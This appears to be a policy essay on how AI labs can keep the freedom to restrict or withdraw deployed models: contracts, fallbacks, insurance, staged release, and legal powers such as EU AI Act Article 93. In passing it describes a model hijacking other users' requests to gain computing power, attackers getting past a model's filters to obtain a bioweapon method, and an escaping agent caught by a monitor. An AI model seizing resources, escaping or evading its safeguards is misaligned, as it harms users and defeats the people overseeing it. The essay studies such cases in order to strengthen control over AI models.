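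Her ruling did not end the lawsuit, but it left Parler with a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Parler returned in February with a new host. By the time a court could have decided the full case, the order Parler sought would have been of little use.

An AI customer whose lab withdrew a flawed model would resemble Alegeus more than Parler. It would have broken no rule, the supplier would be at fault, and it might be able to argue that the withdrawal would harm patients or pensioners. Labs' standard terms promise much less than Alegeus said its contract did, but a judge deciding within a day might see only some of the documents. Neither case is a strong precedent, because Rothstein ruled at an early stage in Parler's case and Alegeus settled before DigiCert could challenge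 the order at a full hearing.

### What carries over to AI models

Certificate authorities can tell an angry customer that the rules leave them no choice, and the customer can't escape those rules by moving to a competitor. A lab that withdraws a model on its own initiative can't say this, because labs have no common rule on when to withdraw a model, and a rival may keep selling one with the same weakness. Customers therefore have more reason to press a lab than a certificate authority. Yet DigiCert's customers got four extra days even though the rule was binding and the replacement was identical.

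Being able to install a replacement certificate quickly mattered more than having an identical one available. Let's Encrypt's customers, many of them with automated systems, replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in under 48 hours. Most of DigiCert's customers replaced certificates by hand, and many couldn't do it within a day. An AI customer with a tested, automatic fallback might move faster than a bank that changes certificates by hand, although the AI customer would still have to check the new model's answers.

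Let's Encrypt also managed its delay better because it could sort certificates automatically, using scans that showed which ones had been replaced, while DigiCert had to read customers' explanations during the emergency. A lab can see how heavily each customer uses a model, but usually not whether the requests come from a hospital ward or a marketing department. Unless it has asked beforehand, it would have to assess many such claims during the crisis, as DigiCert did, and the customers with the best lawyers might get the first exemptions.

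Integrators' promises to their own customers would add to the pressure on the lab. An integrator that guarantees its clients 30 days' notice of any model change can't keep that promise if the lab withdraws the model overnight. The guarantee doesn't bind the lab, but it gives the integrator a reason to sue and, as Alegeus showed, evidence of harm to put before a judge.

The right amount of notice depends on what people can do with the product during the notice period. For an ordinary model retirement, a long period does the public almost no harm. When the product itself is dangerous, as with Facebook's data on users' friends, a notice period also gives anyone who wants to misuse it more time to do so.

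## Proposals for keeping the freedom to stop

DigiCert had to judge its customers' pleas with a deadline hours away. An AI lab could decide well before a crisis which customers should keep access longest, who gets a refund and who may give the order to stop. O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew up a plan for this in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), about six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They expected businesses to depend increasingly on AI models, and customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to press labs harder not to restrict the models.

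### Five ways to restrict a model

O'Brien and colleagues sorted a lab's options into five classes, which the lab can combine. Their plan doesn't cover models that users can download, because a lab can't recall those.

| Response | Example in the plan | Closest example since |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Anthropic's list of approved organisations for Mythos |
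| Limit how often people use it | Cap the number of requests per hour | None in the main safety cases of 2026 |
| Limit what it can do | Filter out dangerous answers | Fable 5's classifiers |
| Limit what it is for | Ban high-stakes applications | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which it set in advance |
| Shut it down | Take it off the market, cut the power or destroy it | Fable 5 in June 2026, under a government order |

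The paper illustrates these choices with invented emergencies. In one, a lab raises its cap on requests, and people use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The lab restores the cap for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters and obtain a method for making airborne rabies. The lab decides against keeping approved customers connected, because attackers could break into their accounts. Exempting hospitals is therefore safe only if attackers can't get in through their accounts.

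In a third emergency, a model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. By 5 a.m., the security team has worked out that someone or something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down without asking anyone because the lab's written plan allows it.

Such a plan would list the evidence that triggers each response and name the people who can order it. The lab would train its staff to use the plan and ask the cloud companies that run its models to adopt it. It would also write agreed fallbacks into its contracts with customers whose failure could endanger people, and contact those customers first in an emergency.

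Labs have since adopted several of these measures, though not necessarily because of the paper. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, and in September OpenAI's monitoring system detected an escaping agent within 15 minutes. The advice on dependence has had less visible effect, and there is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI requires customers in dangerous lines of work to keep a tested fallback.

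### Settling compensation beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to make exceptions to any uptime guarantee, so that a contract doesn't push them to restore a dangerous model. The labs' standard terms promise so little that they hardly need such exceptions, which would matter more in large customers' private contracts and in agreements with cloud partners. They also recommend that any partner with its own copy of a model should have to follow the lab's decision to restrict it. Such a clause in Microsoft's licence would settle whether Microsoft could keep running a model that OpenAI had withdrawn.

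Fixing compensation in advance spares both sides a lawsuit, but it can make a lab slower to stop. In the earlier invented example, suspending a model cost the lab $0.3 billion, and the lab stood to bear $2 billion of any harm, so it would suspend once the chance of harm passed 15%. If it also had to refund $0.1 billion, its threshold would rise:

(0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 20%

A refund would leave society's threshold at 4%, because it only moves money from the lab to its customers. It does, however, give customers some assurance that the lab isn't using safety as a pretext, since a lab that must pay to suspend a model has less to gain from a false alarm.

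A lab could avoid the trade-off by charging customers less from the start in return for the right to suspend. It would give up that money whether or not it later stopped, so its threshold would remain at 15%. The customer would bear the loss from a suspension and would need to save the discount or spend it on a fallback. Many customers would probably do neither, and would be just as angry when the lab suspended the model.

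A clause between a lab and an integrator also doesn't change what the integrator has promised its own clients. Unless the integrator writes the same exception into its contracts with them, it will still have a reason to go to court, as Alegeus did.

### Fallbacks and rehearsals

The proposal with the best evidence is to maintain a fallback. Programmers who lost access to Fable 5 did about as much work with Opus 4.8, and *Deployment Corrections* suggests that essential services could also fall back on ordinary software or human operators. The lab pays to keep an older model running, and the customer pays to test the fallback and keep any human operators trained.

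The older model may have the same fault, however. After the night-time shutdown in the invented case, the lab refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked them all. Suppose a fallback would cut the lab's cost of suspending from $0.3 billion to $0.06 billion, but there is a one-in-four chance that it shares the flaw and has to go too. The expected cost is then:

(0.75 × 0.06) + (0.25 × 0.3) = $0.12 billion

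The lab's threshold doubles from 3% to 6%, which is still much better than 15%. A model from another lab is less likely to share the fault, but it takes more work to adapt and may be short of capacity when needed. In some jobs, a fallback may encourage too much reliance on AI. O'Brien and colleagues give the extreme example of a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where limiting the model's involvement from the start may be safer than a backup.

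Rehearsals would reveal some of these problems. A lab could switch volunteers to the fallback for an hour, then repeat the exercise with more customers and less warning. Customers would get some worse answers, and the lab would have to staff the exercise and handle complaints. Certificate authorities must now test their plans for mass revocation every year, but these tests are too new to show whether they work. A lab's drill could easily be too gentle, since the volunteers would tend to be the best prepared customers, and an hour is too short to exhaust the clerks who step in for an insurer's AI agent.

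The lab's own staff also need practice. In June Anthropic removed Fable 5 in under five hours, but it was following a legal order and did not have to decide whether to act. A drill in which the evidence is ambiguous and two executives disagree would be a better test of whether it could stop by choice.

### Releasing a model slowly

Labs find it easiest to withdraw a model before anyone has built on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that few users depended on either model yet, and worry that companies would hesitate longer over models that other businesses had built into their products.

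A staged release extends this early period. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that it had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better ones. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the training delay.

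Anthropic announced the three measures 11 days after listing its shares, so public shareholders have not made a voluntary delay impossible. But none of the measures takes away a product that customers already use, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw one.

A staged release delays the lab's sales and makes customers outside the first group wait. The method can fail if the first group becomes dependent on the model during the trial. Members of this group are often the lab's largest and best-connected partners, and Anthropic let its early partners keep access to Mythos 5 during its partial pause in August. A time limit on early access, with no promise of renewal, would make it clearer to partners that they shouldn't build anything essential on the model yet.

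### Reserves, insurance and exit plans

A lab's cash reserves come at its shareholders' expense, because the lab could have spent the money on chips or research. The reserves are little help in a crisis if the lab has already promised them to its suppliers.

Insurance would spread the cost when a lab has to pull a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could form a mutual association to cover part of a member's losses, like the protection and indemnity clubs in which shipowners pool their largest liabilities. Each lab would pay premiums and presumably pass some of the expense on to customers.

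What the policy covers matters a great deal. If it repaid 80% of the lab's losses from suspending, the lab's threshold in the invented example would fall from 15% to 3%. If it also covered 80% of the lab's share of the harm, the lab would have only $0.4 billion at stake instead of $2 billion:

0.06 ÷ 0.4 = 15%

The two effects would cancel out, and the lab would be no more ready to stop than it was without insurance. A club should therefore cover the cost of withdrawing a model much more generously than the damage the model does. A lab might still release models carelessly if it knew others would pay for the recall, which is one reason the club would need strict membership conditions. A flaw common to several labs would also produce several large claims at once, and there are so few frontier labs that hardly any would be left to pay them. There is no public sign that labs have set up such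 a club.

Customers' exit plans require almost nothing from the lab. European banks must already have them for important functions, but most other businesses don't have to, and a plan can fail if every customer has chosen the same alternative. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could coordinate the move to backup systems where critical infrastructure is involved. If capacity were scarce, CISA could ask the remaining labs to serve power companies before marketing departments, but it would need to set the order of priority beforehand.

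### Legal powers to stop a model

All of these arrangements leave the decision with the lab. A public authority could instead order a withdrawal, and the lab could then tell its partners that it had no choice.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for safeguards if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during this dialogue that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

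A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. That is large enough to matter, and a lab could cite it to a cloud partner that objected to a withdrawal. But a dialogue takes time, and customers can lobby both the Commission and the lab while it goes on.

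The Commission also has to learn about the danger. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report one from May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may be part of the reason.

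California's SB 1047 would instead have left the decision to the lab but required it to be able to act. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build the capability to shut it down promptly and describe when it would do so. Cloud providers would also have needed to be able to shut down the computing resources of customers large enough to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

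SB 1047 also dealt with dependence directly. It would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A lab could have relied on this to keep a hospital connected for another day while cutting off everyone else, but a hospital's lawyers could also have cited it to argue that the lab had moved too fast. The bill didn't explain how to weigh a disruption against the danger of leaving the model on, so each lab would have had to work that out itself, preferably in advance.

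### Amodei's plan

The plan Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026 would strengthen the US government's powers, letting it block a frontier model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The plan would also limit how quickly labs could use each new model to build a better one, and would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

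In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its example has made other companies more careful. But Stanton reports that he thinks nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, since a single company that defects could endanger the public.

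The power to block a release or a training run would do the most to reduce the constraints from partners, because it would apply before they depended on the model. Anthropic had already proposed in June that the government should be able to reverse a deployment that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Reversing a deployment would hurt customers more than blocking a release, but it would cover faults that testers missed. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, included an outside evaluator with no power to block anything. Such an evaluator could give a lab's leaders a reason to stop that partners would find hard to dismiss, but leaders who wanted to continue could ignore the evaluator.

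Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats would require labs to get permission from a new federal department before working on advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passed.

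### Would a rule for every lab remove the fear of rivals?

Each lab may prefer that everyone slow down but be afraid to go first, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. AI company employees tried to prepare a way out of this problem with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter they published on 28 July 2026.

The letter, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and a few days later Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. OpenAI itself endorsed the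 aim and said the world might at some point need to slow AI progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A rule that applies to all labs would work well for a training pause. If no lab may train a model above a certain level, a customer who leaves a cautious lab can't get a better model elsewhere. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes one version, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds. A treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would also stop dangerous advances but keep today's safe AI applications available, so customers would have little reason to resist.

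Withdrawing a model already in use is harder. If only one lab's model is faulty, a fair rule would let its rivals keep selling theirs, and the lab would lose customers just as it does now. If every lab's model has the fault and all must be withdrawn, no lab gains at another's expense, but customers have no substitute. They would suffer more than if a single lab had stopped, and would have a stronger reason to unite against the order. A rule for every lab therefore reduces pressure from competitors much more than pressure from customers.

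It would not pay the bills for computing power either. Anthropic's commitments to its cloud partners would continue during a pause unless their contracts or the law suspended them. A pause would also affect suppliers differently. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei when he first called for a slower pace in September, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already opposed the idea. Microsoft sells models from several labs and could keep selling them. Nvidia depends more on labs' demand for new chips. Neither man's motives are certain, but their positions are what one would expect given what their companies sell.

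A national rule would also leave foreign labs free to continue. The AI Futures Project argues that starting with domestic regulation may still be good, and Amodei would combine it with tight controls on chip exports to China. A European bank that disliked American delays could still try a Chinese open model, as some businesses considered doing after June.

### Capture, competition law and arbitrary orders

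Critics suspect the labs' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, agreed that AI needed regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. They have a point, because a rule that slows everyone could preserve the leader's position, and a large company can afford inspections that might ruin a small one. Legislators could reduce these risks by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by keeping the labs' employees, investors and cloud partners off the body that sets the thresholds.

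Labs that agreed to delay their products could also break competition law, because customers would get less than they would under competition. Some AI companies want an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise talks about safety. A law that set the pace directly would avoid much of the problem, since each lab would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals.

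Officials might still misuse the power. In June the government forced Fable 5 offline with a private letter on doubtful legal grounds, and it has tried to punish Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Amodei's plan calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process could include published standards, a quick ruling, a right to appeal to a court, and a requirement that the government prove its case.

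Those protections take time, which an emergency may not allow. They also give partners a new way to apply pressure, since a cloud company or a group of large customers could lobby the regulator to block a model or leave it alone. One compromise would let officials suspend a model immediately, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless they justified it to a judge. Under that rule, June's order would have lapsed on the 26th, several days before the government lifted it, unless officials had explained in court why Fable 5 should stay offline.
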